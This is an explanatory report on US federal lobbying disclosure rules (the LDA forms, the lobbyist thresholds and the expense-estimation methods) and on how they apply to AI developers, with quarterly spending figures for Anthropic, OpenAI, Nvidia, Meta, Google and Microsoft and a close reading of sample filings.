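# Quarterly lobbying reports as a model for disclosing AI developers' political spending and contact with government

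## What is a lobbying register, and why consider one for AI developers?

Lobbying is the attempt to influence what public officials decide, usually by speaking or writing to them. Companies, unions and charities pay people to do it, and a lobbying register is a public record of who does this paid work, for whom, on what subjects and, in the United States, for how much money. The federal lobbying register is based on the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), which Congress passed in 1995 and has amended several times since. Companies that develop artificial intelligence already file reports under it. A newer question is whether the most advanced of them should disclose more about their political spending and dealings with government because of what they build.

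A registered company may lobby for any law it likes and spend as much as it likes doing so. *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, traces the disclosure law to recurring questions about lobbyists' influence and gives its purpose as making people more aware of what lobbyists do. The hope is that voters and officials judge an argument better when they know who paid for it. The filings also let outsiders measure things they could not otherwise see. For example, *Generative Influence*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, used them to count more than 3,500 people lobbying on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists.

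The forms also limit what that count can show, a point the education company DeepLearning.AI raised in its news item *AI Lobby Expands*. A filing shows that an organisation tried to influence AI policy, but not whether it wanted strict rules or none, or how much of the discussion concerned AI rather than other subjects, such as taxes.

### The three forms

Two officers of Congress, the Clerk of the House of Representatives and the Secretary of the Senate, keep the register together. Most of the vocabulary comes from their *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). The "client" is the person or organisation that pays for the lobbying. The "registrant" files the forms and is either a lobbying firm or an organisation with lobbyists on its own staff.

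- The LD-1 is the registration, which a registrant files when it starts lobbying for a client.
- The LD-2 is the quarterly activity report, which gives the client, the individual lobbyists, the general subjects (as codes from a fixed list), the chambers of Congress and federal agencies they lobbied, and the income or expenses involved.
- The LD-203 is the half-yearly contribution report, in which registrants and individual lobbyists each list certain political contributions and certain payments connected with officials, such as the costs of events.

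The forms rely on a fairly narrow definition of lobbying. A "lobbying contact" is a communication to a "covered official" on a client's behalf about federal law, policy or similar matters, and "lobbying activities" are those contacts plus the research and planning that support them. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president and vice-president, the staff of the Executive Office of the President, the top ranks of the agencies, some political appointees, and generals and admirals. Most senior career civil servants are not covered, so a briefing from an AI company's engineer to a career expert at a technical agency is not a lobbying contact, even if it shapes what the agency does next.

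The Clerk and the Secretary give advice and check filings, but they cannot write binding rules or punish anyone. The US attorney's office in Washington is responsible for enforcement.

### From 1946 to 2018

Congress first required lobbyists to register in 1946, as part of a larger law reorganising its own work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure* (2021), the act required people who lobbied Congress to keep detailed financial records and file quarterly statements, which the Clerk had to keep for two years. It lacked the specific thresholds and definitions that came later, a serious weakness because the law depended on people recognising that it applied to them. By 1995 the House Judiciary Committee was describing the rules as a "patchwork". It wanted one statute for all professional lobbyists and a "more effective and equitable system"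 for administering and enforcing it.

The LDA replaced the 1946 act that year. It defined who counts as a lobbyist and what counts as a contact, and it covered lobbying of the executive branch as well as Congress. The committee's stated aim was to "strengthen public confidence in government", but the new law required reports only every six months, while the old one had required them every quarter. Technical amendments in 1998 revised the definitions and let some nonprofits reuse the lobbying estimates they already made for tax purposes.

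The system took its present shape in 2007, when Congress passed the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act to require more disclosure, more often. From January 2008, registrants returned to quarterly reports, which they filed electronically through a single system instead of sending paper to both offices. The Clerk and the Secretary had to publish the reports online. The act also created the contribution report. A later amendment, the Justice Against Corruption on K Street Act of 2018, requires registrants to disclose whether any lobbyist they list has been convicted of bribery, fraud, perjury or one of several similar offences.

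Each change required more detailed, earlier or clearer disclosure. The duty to disclose still begins when particular people do a certain amount of paid lobbying.

### Companies that file for themselves

The register covers companies that do their own lobbying as well as the law firms and consultancies that lobby for clients. Under the LDA, an organisation that employs its own lobbyists counts as its own client, and it must register and report like any lobbying firm once its lobbying costs pass a modest threshold. If it also hires outside firms, it includes what it pays them in its own quarterly expenses, and those firms file separately for the same client.

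The large AI companies are therefore already in the register. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), uses the latest filings of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Google and Meta also file. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* ranked both, along with Microsoft, as the top spenders on AI lobbying in 2025. A law that only required these companies to file lobbying reports would change nothing.

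The reason for filing could change. Under the LDA, a company registers because it employs a lobbyist, meaning someone who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of their working time for the company on lobbying activities over three months. A chief executive who sees a dozen senators in a year and otherwise runs the business may well never meet this test. A company with no employee who meets it files nothing of its own, whatever its size.

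Alternatively, a statute could require every frontier developer to file a quarterly account of its political activity (a "developer report"), whether or not anyone on its staff meets the test for a lobbyist. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, and laws usually identify such companies by their revenue and the computing power they use in training. This requirement would cover a slightly different set of companies from the current register. Nvidia, for example, files under the LDA, but its main business is selling chips, so whether it owed a developer report would depend on which model training the statute covered.

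A developer report could also cover spending that has no line on an LD-2, especially election spending through super PACs and dark money groups. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates, and it must name its donors. A dark money group, often a nonprofit under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, spends on politics without naming its donors. The two can be closely linked, as in the case of Leading the Future. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes it as a super PAC network whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and as part of a wider campaign that also uses associated nonprofits and advertising.

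That example supports the idea of a developer report but also complicates it. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor and trains no frontier models, and a filing by OpenAI would leave out Brockman's own donations unless the law also covered executives. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by the election law nonprofit Campaign Legal Center, treats companies, executives and investors as a single small group of donors to super PACs and dark money groups before the 2026 midterm elections. A reporting duty on developers alone would cover only the companies, so the case for one depends partly on how much of the money the companies themselves give.

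### Why the question has come up now

Congress is deciding what rules these companies will operate under. POGO cites a count by the American Action Forum, a think tank, of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, about half of which the forum classes as aimed at reducing harms. One bill, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. At the strict end, a bill from Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until a new federal regulator is running, according to the sponsors' own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*,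 reported that this bill was gaining support as Democrats prepared to take control of Congress, though it was unclear whether moderates would back it. State AI laws are also at stake, because the White House has published a framework for a national policy that would override them. For a frontier developer, the possible outcomes range from roughly a paperwork cost to something close to the end of its main line of business.

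The companies also have information that legislators need. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* quotes Representative Don Beyer, the lead co-sponsor of another disclosure bill, as saying that its drafters had held "lots of conversations with all these foundation models", meaning the firms that make them, and had tried to "minimize objections". This was not improper, since anyone writing rules for a technology should talk to the people who build it, and Beyer was open about it. But the register would reveal little about those conversations. If they counted as lobbying contacts at all, the companies' LD-2s would show that they had lobbied the House under some subject code, but would not have to name the member they spoke to or the changes they asked for.

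POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than in the same quarter a year earlier.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that the people who run AI companies are likely to lobby against restraint even where continued development is risky for everyone else. They tend to believe in the benefits of building advanced AI and stand to gain a great deal from it. The paper adds that the companies might use their own systems to sway public opinion, and cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics.

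This is a prediction about motives, and the current evidence is mixed. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a nonprofit called the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". According to the same article, the companies' positions vary and some favour more oversight. The register cannot settle this disagreement because it does not record which side anyone took. People who want more disclosure could reasonably treat this omission as their best argument, but it would justify a new form only if that form included filers' positions, which the LD-2 does not.

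Campaign Legal Center argues that AI donors are copying the cryptocurrency industry's recent approach to elections, and that oil and pharmaceutical companies have spent heavily on politics for decades. If AI companies are acting as other rich industries do when threatened with regulation, the natural remedy is better disclosure for every industry, and a rule for AI developers alone is harder to justify. It would need some further reason, such as the severity of AI's risks or the small number of firms that understand the systems.

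### Has anyone proposed it?

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no bill, official report or published proposal that would make frontier developers report their political spending and government contacts because they are frontier developers. This is less certain for the states, where a little-noticed bill could contain such a clause, than for the federal bills that have drawn press attention.

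Several proposals cover part of what such a register would. Campaign Legal Center wants stronger transparency rules that would make it easier to "follow the money", and tighter enforcement of the rule that outside spending be independent of candidates. It proposes these reforms for election finance generally, using the AI industry as a case study. Most AI proposals concern the technology rather than developers' political activity. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* on a bipartisan transparency bill from Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford. Under the bill, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

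The proposal closest in form is probably the AUDIT AI Act, a finance bill that two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced in November. According to IANS's *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026), it would direct the Securities and Exchange Commission to write rules making public companies outside the financial sector identify their AI infrastructure financing in their annual and quarterly reports. The sponsors want investors to see debts and commitments that companies now hold in joint ventures and separate entities. Companies would have to make these regular, public disclosures because of their own position, not because of how their staff spend their time. But the bill would apply to public companies, and in September OpenAI and Anthropic were still only moving towards a stock market listing. It also doesn't cover political spending, and nobody seems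 to have drafted an equivalent that does.

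## Who must register, and how is the quarterly figure worked out?

Anyone drafting a developer report would probably start from the LDA's definitions, because the large AI companies already apply them every quarter. The details of those definitions determine which companies file and how much spending they report.

### Who counts as a lobbyist

Under the U.S. Code, a person counts as a client's lobbyist if they make more than one lobbying contact and lobbying takes up at least 20 per cent of their time for that client over three months.

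A lobbyist can easily make two contacts. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate count telephoning one covered official in the morning and another in the afternoon about the same bill as two. A call that breaks off and resumes later might count as one, but they presume that discussions with the same official on different days are separate contacts. The second contact can come in a later quarter than the first.

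The 20 per cent test covers more than contact with officials. Following a bill's progress counts towards it if the company expects to contact officials about the bill later. The same person must meet both tests to count as a lobbyist. In another of the Clerk and Secretary's examples, one lawyer at a firm spends 15 per cent of her time for a client on lobbying and speaks to officials, while a colleague spends 25 per cent and speaks to none. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register for that client, even if the client pays it a large sum for lobbying.

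The percentage is a share of the person's work for one client, so a company's own employee needs far more hours to reach it than an outside lawyer. An employee on a 40-hour week works about 520 hours in three months and reaches 20 per cent after 104 hours of lobbying. A lawyer who works for the company for only 20 hours in that time reaches 20 per cent after four hours. A chief executive who works 60 hours a week needs 156 hours. If that executive met a dozen senators for an hour each and spent four hours preparing for each meeting, the total would be 60 hours, or about 8 per cent.

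It matters less that an executive doesn't meet the test if the company also employs someone who clearly meets it, as the large AI developers do. Once the company has registered, its reported costs include everyone's lobbying time, even that of people who spend well under 20 per cent of their time lobbying.

### The spending threshold and the deadline

An organisation with its own lobbyists need not register if its lobbying expenses in a quarter do not exceed $16,000 and it does not expect them to. For a lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500 of quarterly income from a particular client. The statute originally set these thresholds at $10,000 and $2,500, and it adjusts both every four years for consumer prices. According to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements* (2026), the current figures took effect in January 2025 and will next change on 1 January 2029.

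The in-house threshold applies to the whole organisation's lobbying costs, including the time of staff who are not lobbyists and payments to outside firms. For example, a trade association that employs a lobbyist, spends $10,000 on its own staff's lobbying and pays an outside firm $7,000 has to register, because its costs total $17,000. The quarterly threshold is low for a frontier developer, since the pay of one full-time lobbyist on $70,000 a year would exceed it.

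The company then has 45 days to register. The 45 days start when it hires someone to make more than one contact and to lobby for at least a fifth of their time or, if sooner, when an employee who already spends that much time lobbying makes a second contact. The Clerk and Secretary give the example of an employee who spends a quarter of her time on a legislative issue and contacts her local congressman in June, expecting to do so only once. Her company does not have to register yet. In August her supervisor tells her to follow up, and the second contact makes her a lobbyist. After registering, a company must file every quarter until it formally ends its registration. If it did no lobbying in a quarter, it ticks a box to say so.

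Each legal entity in a corporate group decides for itself whether it must register. A developer that is a subsidiary with its own lobbyist registers separately, and names its parent on the form if the parent helps fund and direct the lobbying. But if a parent actually controls lobbyists who work for several subsidiaries, the Clerk and Secretary accept a single registration from the parent. An AI developer in such a group might then have no report of its own, and the parent's total would mix AI lobbying with lobbying on the group's other business.

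### Which conversations count

A communication is a lobbying contact only if it concerns one of four subjects: federal legislation; rules, executive orders and other federal policy; the running of federal programmes, including the award of contracts, grants and licences; or nominations that need Senate confirmation. The speaker does not have to argue for anything. On the face of the definition, a company makes a lobbying contact when it sends a researcher to explain to committee staff how the computing threshold in a draft bill would work, or when it makes a sales call to a covered defence official about a new contract.

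The person contacted must also be a covered official. All congressional aides are covered, however junior, but most agency staff are not. Anyone unsure whether someone is covered may ask, and the official's office has to answer. Officials who are lobbied in person or by telephone can also ask whether the person lobbying them is registered and for which client.

The statute then lists 19 exceptions. Several cover statements the public can usually see anyway, such as testimony to a congressional committee, written comments in a public proceeding, speeches and articles. An AI company can submit a hundred pages on a proposed rule in reply to an agency's public notice without making a lobbying contact.

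Communications that the government compels are also exempt, including answers to a subpoena and anything that a federal contract, grant or licence requires a company to tell an agency. The Clerk and Secretary give the example of a contractor that provides technical assistance to an agency. The technical discussions that the contract requires are exempt, but an attempt to influence policy or win a new contract is still a lobbying contact. A developer that supplies models to a federal agency would have to make the same distinction, perhaps within one meeting.

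Another exception covers written responses to a covered official's request for specific information. An email answering a Senate aide's question about model training is exempt, but the same answer over the telephone is not, at least on the wording of the statute. The law also exempts communications that a company could not report without revealing legally protected information, which could include some classified briefings.

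Administrative requests, such as asking for a meeting or for the status of a bill, are not lobbying contacts if the caller does not try to influence the official. The Clerk and Secretary also consider who is calling. In their example, a former chief of staff who is now a paid lobbyist calls her old boss to ask about a bill that affects her client. Although she raises only routine matters, they think the client would presumably expect the call to be part of an effort to influence the official.

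Work on an excepted communication can still count as lobbying activity if it supports a later contact. A status call that helps prepare for a lobbying meeting therefore counts towards the caller's 20 per cent threshold and the company's lobbying costs.

### What the forms show

The U.S. Code (2018) requires the registration form, the LD-1, to identify the registrant and the client, describe their business and list the issues on which the registrant expects to lobby. The form must also name each lobbyist and any covered government position the lobbyist held in the previous 20 years. It must identify certain foreign entities, including any that owns at least 20 per cent of the client, which could matter for developers with large overseas investors.

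The quarterly LD-2 is due 20 days after the quarter ends. It contains:

- the names of the registrant and client, with any changes to the registration;
- whether the client is a state or local government body;
- a code for each general issue area in which the registrant lobbied;
- under each code, the specific issues, including bill numbers and executive actions as far as practicable;
- under each code, the houses of Congress and federal agencies that the registrant's lobbyists contacted;
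- under each code, the lobbyists who worked on it, and the interest of any foreign entity named in the registration;
- an estimate of total lobbying income (for a firm) or expenses (for an organisation with its own lobbyists);
- the convictions that the 2018 amendment requires registrants to disclose.

The LD-2 has no field for officials' names, the company's position, the date or number of meetings, or the amount spent on each issue. A company that spoke once to one senator's aide about chip exports could therefore file the same entry as a company that met forty senators about them.

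The fields for issues and agencies also leave out much of what senior people do, because they cover only the work of lobbyists. If the only person from a company to visit the Commerce Department is a chief executive who falls below the 20 per cent test, the company includes the cost of the trip in its total but does not have to name the chief executive or list the department.

Some filers used to list only bill numbers in the field for specific issues. The Clerk and Secretary consider this inadequate for three reasons. The statute requires specific issues "including" bill numbers, so a number alone is incomplete. A long bill may contain many unrelated provisions, only one of which interests the client. Even when a bill has a single subject, the reader would have to look it up, whereas the entry should be "adequate, standing alone, to inform the public". The Clerk and Secretary's model entry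 for a client interested in cleaning up polluted military sites gives the bill number, the name of the defence appropriations act, the relevant title and the words "all provisions relating to environmental restoration".

A developer that followed this model might write "H.R. 1234, provisions on independent audits of AI models". A reader would then know which clauses the company had lobbied on, but not whether it wanted to strengthen or remove them. Some entries do reveal the company's aim. A company that reports lobbying on a "temporary tariff suspension" for a chemical, for example, probably wants the suspension. But the statute doesn't require companies to disclose their aim.

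The LD-203, the contribution report, is due by 30 July and 30 January. Registrants and lobbyists list their contributions to any federal candidate, officeholder, leadership PAC (a fundraising committee that a politician runs in addition to the campaign's own) or party committee to which they gave at least $200 in the half-year. Super PACs are not on that list. The report also includes gifts of $200 or more to presidential libraries and inaugural committees, payments for events that honour covered officials or meetings held in their name, and payments to organisations they control.

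Filers name officials in the contributions report, as recipients or guests of honour. If a registrant pays $3,000 towards a dinner at which it knows a senator will receive an award, it reports the payment and names the senator. If the senator only gives a speech at the registrant's own conference, the registrant normally reports nothing. Filers must also certify that they know the congressional rules on gifts and travel and have not knowingly broken them, so lobbyists who gave no money still have to file. Executives who are not lobbyists do not have to file.

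### Trade associations and coalitions

When a coalition or trade association hires lobbyists, the client is the association, not its members. A developer that lobbies through an association might therefore not appear in the association's filings. The association must name a member as an "affiliated organisation" only if the member contributes more than $5,000 towards the lobbying in a quarter and takes an active part in planning, supervising or controlling it.

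The Clerk and Secretary use examples to show that a company must be named only if it meets both conditions. In the first, a company pays $30,000 a month towards an association's lobbying, attends the annual meeting, hands over a list of its legislative priorities and answers occasional questions. The association does not have to name the company, because the company's role is passive. In the second, a company sits on the committee that runs the lobbying but pays only $1,000 a month, so the association does not have to name it either. A company would have to be named if it gave $50,000 to a ten-member coalition and its vice-president helped to direct the coalition's strategy.

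An association can also leave an affiliated member off the form if the association's public website lists that member and the form gives the web address. This exception does not apply if the member directs the lobbying "in whole or major part". The Clerk and Secretary regard about 20 per cent control as enough to meet that test.

### Estimating the total

The statute requires only a "good faith estimate" of lobbying expenses. The Clerk and Secretary accept any reasonable system that the company follows in good faith, and give two examples. A company can ask its professional staff what percentage of their time went to lobbying and apply the average to its budget. If it lobbies out of a Washington office, it can instead report that office's entire budget and add the cost of outside lobbyists, events and trips by other staff. Filers have no duty to create or keep documents that support the figure,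 according to the GAO, Congress's audit agency, although the Clerk and Secretary recommend keeping them for six years.

A company that uses the LDA's own definitions marks a box for "Method A". It adds up the following costs:

- **Staff time.** All employees' lobbying time counts, whether or not they are lobbyists. When the chief executive of a defence contractor flies to Washington to discuss renewing a contract, the company includes the air fare and a share of the executive's pay. It does the same for the research assistant who wrote the talking points.
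- **Outside firms.** Their lobbying fees count in full.
- **Trade association dues.** The company must ask each association what share of its dues pays for lobbying, and include that share in the quarter when it pays. The LD-2 has no field for the association's name.
- **Overhead and travel.** A reasonable share of office costs and support staff belongs in the total.

Method A excludes lobbying of state governments and advertising that urges the public to contact officials, but the cost of planning them sometimes counts. In an example from the Clerk and Secretary, a company wants a bypass around a city. Its federal and state lobbyists write a joint plan to use in federal lobbying, and the plan includes advertisements asking residents to contact their representatives. The company reports the cost of producing the plan, including the state lobbyists' time, but not the cost of placing the advertisements.

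Filers round any total above $5,000 to the nearest $10,000 and report anything less as under $5,000. Rounding makes almost no difference for large companies, but it can badly distort small sums. For example, a firm that earns $5,700 from a client reports $10,000.

In one quarter, a hypothetical AI developer spends $150,000 on its lobbyists' pay, $42,000 on the time its executives and researchers gave to lobbying, $25,000 on travel and overhead, $90,000 on outside lobbying firms and $60,000 on the lobbying share of its association dues. Under Method A, its expenses total $367,000, which it rounds to $370,000 in its report.

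### Counting the same money twice

Suppose the developer's $90,000 went to two firms, which earned $52,000 and $38,000. Each firm files its own LD-2 naming the developer as client, and they report $50,000 and $40,000. Someone who searches the register for the developer's name will find three reports, which add up to $460,000. The developer spent only $367,000, so the sum is about a quarter too high, because the developer's total already includes the firms' fees.

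When a company files for itself, its own total is therefore the correct figure for its spending. The firms' reports are still useful because they list the firms' lobbyists and the issues and agencies they worked on, which the company's LD-2 does not. If a company does not file for itself, the firms' reports are the only figures available, and adding them together is reasonable, but the sum omits the cost of the company's own executives' time. It can also count money twice if one firm subcontracts part of the work to another, since both may report the same fee as income.

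Dues create the same problem across an industry. The developer's $60,000 pays for lobbying that the association reports under its own name, so a researcher who adds the association's total to its members' totals counts that money again.

### The tax-code methods

A company can instead use lobbying figures it already calculates for its taxes. Section 1610 of the U.S. Code gives two such options, neither open to lobbying firms. Method B is for charities that report their lobbying spending to the tax authorities. Method C is for businesses and trade associations that must calculate which lobbying costs they cannot deduct from taxable income. An AI company would normally choose between Methods A and C.

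Method C is based on section 162(e) of the tax code, which denies a deduction for several kinds of political spending. The IRS summary *Nondeductible lobbying and political expenditures* lists them as influencing legislation, taking part in campaigns for or against candidates, trying to influence the public on elections, legislation or referendums, and communicating directly with certain executive officials to influence their actions. "Legislation" includes state legislation, so a Method C total includes state lobbying as well as grassroots advertising, both of which Method A leaves out. The Clerk and Secretary do not allow filers to subtract these amounts.

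Method C is narrower for the executive branch. The tax definition in the U.S. Code (2018) covers the president and vice-president, White House Office staff, cabinet-level officials and their immediate deputies, and the two most senior officers of each other agency in the Executive Office of the President. It normally excludes assistant secretaries in departments and most staff of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on technology, although the LDA covers all of them. The cost of talking to these people about legislation can still count as influencing legislation, but the cost of talking to them about a regulation generally does not. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations, a company that testifies in favour of a proposed regulation, without referring to any specific legislation, is not influencing legislation.

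The invented developer also spent $400,000 on state lobbying and $1 million on grassroots advertising. It spent $50,000 of its original $367,000 discussing federal rules with officials the tax definition leaves out. The table assumes that all of the state lobbying and the advertising concerned legislation, that the developer spent nothing on election campaigns, and that its cost estimates are otherwise the same under both methods.

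| Spending in the quarter | Method A | Method C |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lobbyists' pay | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Executives' and researchers' time | $42,000 | $42,000 |
| Travel and overhead | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Outside firms | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Lobbying share of dues | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Less lobbying of officials outside the tax definition | none | −$50,000 |
| State lobbying | excluded | $400,000 |
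| Grassroots advertising | excluded | $1,000,000 |
| **Total** | **$367,000** | **$1,717,000** |
| **Amount on the LD-2** | **$370,000** | **$1,720,000** |

The assumption about state lobbying matters because the same tax regulations don't count a letter to a state agency about its rules as influencing legislation. If half of the developer's state work had concerned regulators, $200,000 would drop out of the figure. The assumption about campaigns is uncertain. The Clerk and Secretary tell Method C filers to report every expense within the tax definition, which includes campaign spending. But they discuss only state and grassroots lobbying, and they give no example of a company that reports election spending in its LD-2.

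A real Method C figure could also differ because the tax rules have their own way of allocating costs. Under regulations the IRS issued in 1995, a company may treat an employee's lobbying time as zero if it is less than 5 per cent of that person's hours. The exception does not apply to people who speak to legislators or covered executive officials themselves, whose contact time and preparation always count. A researcher who spends two days in a quarter drafting a briefing for the chief executive could therefore add nothing to the Method C total, while Method A would include those two days. If $15,000 of the developer's $42,000 was time of this kind, its Method C total would fall to $1,702,000 and it would report $1,700,000.

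Companies can use any reasonable method to allocate costs to lobbying, and some of the shortcuts produce different results. Under one, a company multiplies the wages for lobbying hours by 1.75 to allow for overhead. Under another, it can leave out the hours of secretarial and support staff but multiplies by 2.25. If lobbyists' wages are $100,000, the first method gives $175,000 and the second $225,000, before travel and outside payments.

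Some commenters on the draft regulations asked the IRS to distinguish educating legislators from influencing them. The IRS refused, explaining that even a balanced or technical analysis of a bill reflects a view on some aspect of it. A developer using Method C therefore could not leave out its researchers' briefings on pending bills by arguing that they only supplied facts.

A company that uses Method C applies the narrower tax definition to its executive-branch lobbying throughout the LD-2, not only in the total. The developer's $50,000 of meetings would therefore be left out of the total and could also be left out of the fields for issues and agencies. The published total would be more than four times as large as under Method A, but the form might show less about whom the company had lobbied in the federal government.

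A company that elects Method C must use it for the whole calendar year but can change methods in January. If the invented developer did that, its reported spending would rise from $370,000 in one quarter to $1,720,000 in the next without any change in its lobbying. The only sign of the switch on the LD-2 would be the box that gives the method, so anyone comparing two companies or two years needs to check that box first.

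## What do the reports show about AI developers?

Anthropic and OpenAI lobby almost entirely on AI and closely related subjects, so their quarterly totals are a fair measure of what each spends to influence federal AI policy. Both totals have increased several-fold since 2024. Meta, Google and Microsoft report larger sums, but they lobby on many other subjects, so their totals are a much poorer measure of their spending on AI policy.

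### Quarterly totals since 2025

The table gives the companies' own reported expenses in millions of dollars. A dash means that the filings, press reports and tracking sites used for the table had no separate figure for that quarter.

| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Nvidia | Meta | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Q1 2025 | 0.36 | 0.56 | – | 8.0 | – | – |
| Q2 2025 | 0.92 | 0.62 | – | 5.8 | 3.2 | – |
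| Q3 2025 | 1.01 | 0.92 | – | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Q4 2025 | 0.84 | 0.89 | – | 6.7 | – | – |
| **All of 2025** | **3.13** | **2.99** | **4.9** | **26.3** | **13.1** | **9.4** |
| Q1 2026 | 1.56 | 1.02 | 1.3 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.97 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 5.99 | 3.57 | 2.69 |
| Q3 2026 | – | – | – | 5.9 | – | – |

Anthropic's 2025 figures come from the tracking site Legilist, and most of OpenAI's come from Ithildin, a site that compiles public records. OpenAI's figure for the first quarter of 2026 is its half-year total, from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, minus the amount in its second-quarter report. Most of the quarterly figures for Meta, Google and Microsoft come from articles on the news site Axios, such as *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The campaign group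 Tech Oversight listed Nvidia's and Microsoft's figures for the first quarter of 2026. Meta's latest figure is from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

The 2025 totals for the four larger companies come from Bloomberg, and DeepLearning.AI repeated them in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Subtracting Meta's spending in the first three quarters from its total leaves about $6.7 million for the fourth quarter. The table leaves out POGO's combined figure for Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia in the third quarter of 2026 because POGO seems to have counted differently.

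Anthropic's reported spending grew fastest, from $100,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to nearly 20 times as much in the second quarter of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives an increase of 344 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, using the rounded figure of $1.6 million. The increase is 333 per cent using the $1.56 million on the form.

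Nvidia reported more lobbying spending than either OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025, but Anthropic overtook it in early 2026. The headline of Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, is true of the two companies combined and of Anthropic alone, but not of OpenAI alone, which reported $50,000 less than Nvidia.

Meta's figures are harder to interpret. Its reported lobbying spending fell by $2.2 million between the first and second quarters of 2025, a drop larger than Anthropic's reported spending in any quarter up to mid-2026. According to Axios (2025), Meta was then lobbying on issues including misinformation, radio spectrum, digital trade, children's online safety and AI, and the fall could have come from any of them.

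### A sample filing

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter is a good example of a fairly detailed LD-2. Anthropic filed it on 20 July, the last day allowed, and reported expenses of $1.97 million.

The previous quarter's report, Anthropic (2026), used Method A, which excludes state lobbying and advertising aimed at the public. The second-quarter figure should exclude them too, since a company can change methods only in January. Anthropic's reported spending rose from $840,000 in the last quarter of 2025 to $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026. Because the first-quarter report used Method A, the increase can't have come from a switch to the broader tax definition, but Anthropic did add three lobbyists.

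Anthropic filed under seven issue codes: computers, science and technology, defence, health, consumer issues, energy and labour. The computer entry has 25 lines, nine of them general, such as "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Oversight". The other 16 are more specific and include 12 bills identified by number, the annual defence authorisation act, the federal budget and the Commerce Department's rule on exports of AI chips.

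Anthropic then repeated those 25 lines word for word under science and technology, and 18 of them under defence. Every line under the other four codes is also a repeat, so the form has 76 lines but only 25 different ones. Counting lines or codes would mainly measure how often Anthropic copied lines, rather than which subjects mattered most to it.

Many entries for bills end with "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence". The phrase is useful for the defence authorisation act, since most of that act concerns other things. It adds nothing for the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act, and a reader can't tell which provisions Anthropic discussed. Several lines mention "distillation", which means training one model on the outputs of another.

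Under the computer, science and defence codes, Anthropic reported lobbying the House, the Senate, the White House Office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. It did not list the Pentagon, although both 2026 reports give Pentagon procurement and the "acceptable use policy" as lobbying issues. Axios reported that in the first quarter the company was fighting the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its technology in classified settings. The first-quarter report lists only the two houses of Congress and the White House Office.

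A dispute like this presumably involved a lot of contact with Pentagon officials. But executives or lawyers may have handled it instead of Anthropic's lobbyists, or the contacts may have fallen outside the legal definition of lobbying. The filings don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that a company can report lobbying Congress about its dispute with a department without listing that department.

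**Lobbyists.** Anthropic named seven people, and the column for past government jobs is blank beside every name. In fact all seven have worked in Congress or the executive branch. Anthropic gave these jobs when it first listed each lobbyist, so the first-quarter report has them for the three new arrivals:

- Benjamin Merkel was a special assistant to the president and Senate liaison until January 2025, and before that spent about 12 years on Senator Murray's staff.
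- Justin Maturo was a House member's deputy chief of staff until January 2026, the same quarter in which Anthropic listed him as a lobbyist, and had earlier worked at the Defense Department.
- Anthony Cimino, who signed the second-quarter report, worked for the Financial Services Committee from 2007 to 2012.

Readers can find the other four lobbyists' previous jobs only in older filings or on a site that has collected them. Legilist shows that one was a House member's chief of staff until April 2025 and another worked in the White House in 2020.

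OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the fourth quarter of 2025 is much shorter and gives expenses of $890,000. Its whole entry under the computer issue code is "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright", and the entries under copyright and under science and technology are no longer than that. The report lists contact with the House, the Senate and the White House Office, plus the Commerce and Labor departments under science and technology. It names no bills, and it names four lobbyists without listing any past jobs for them.

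A smaller developer, Reflection AI (2026), reported $290,000 for the second quarter of 2026, also under Method A. It had one lobbyist, Rachel Appleton, who had lobbied for Anthropic the year before. It listed six government bodies, including the State Department and the National Security Agency. The four issues it listed include an executive order, identified by number.

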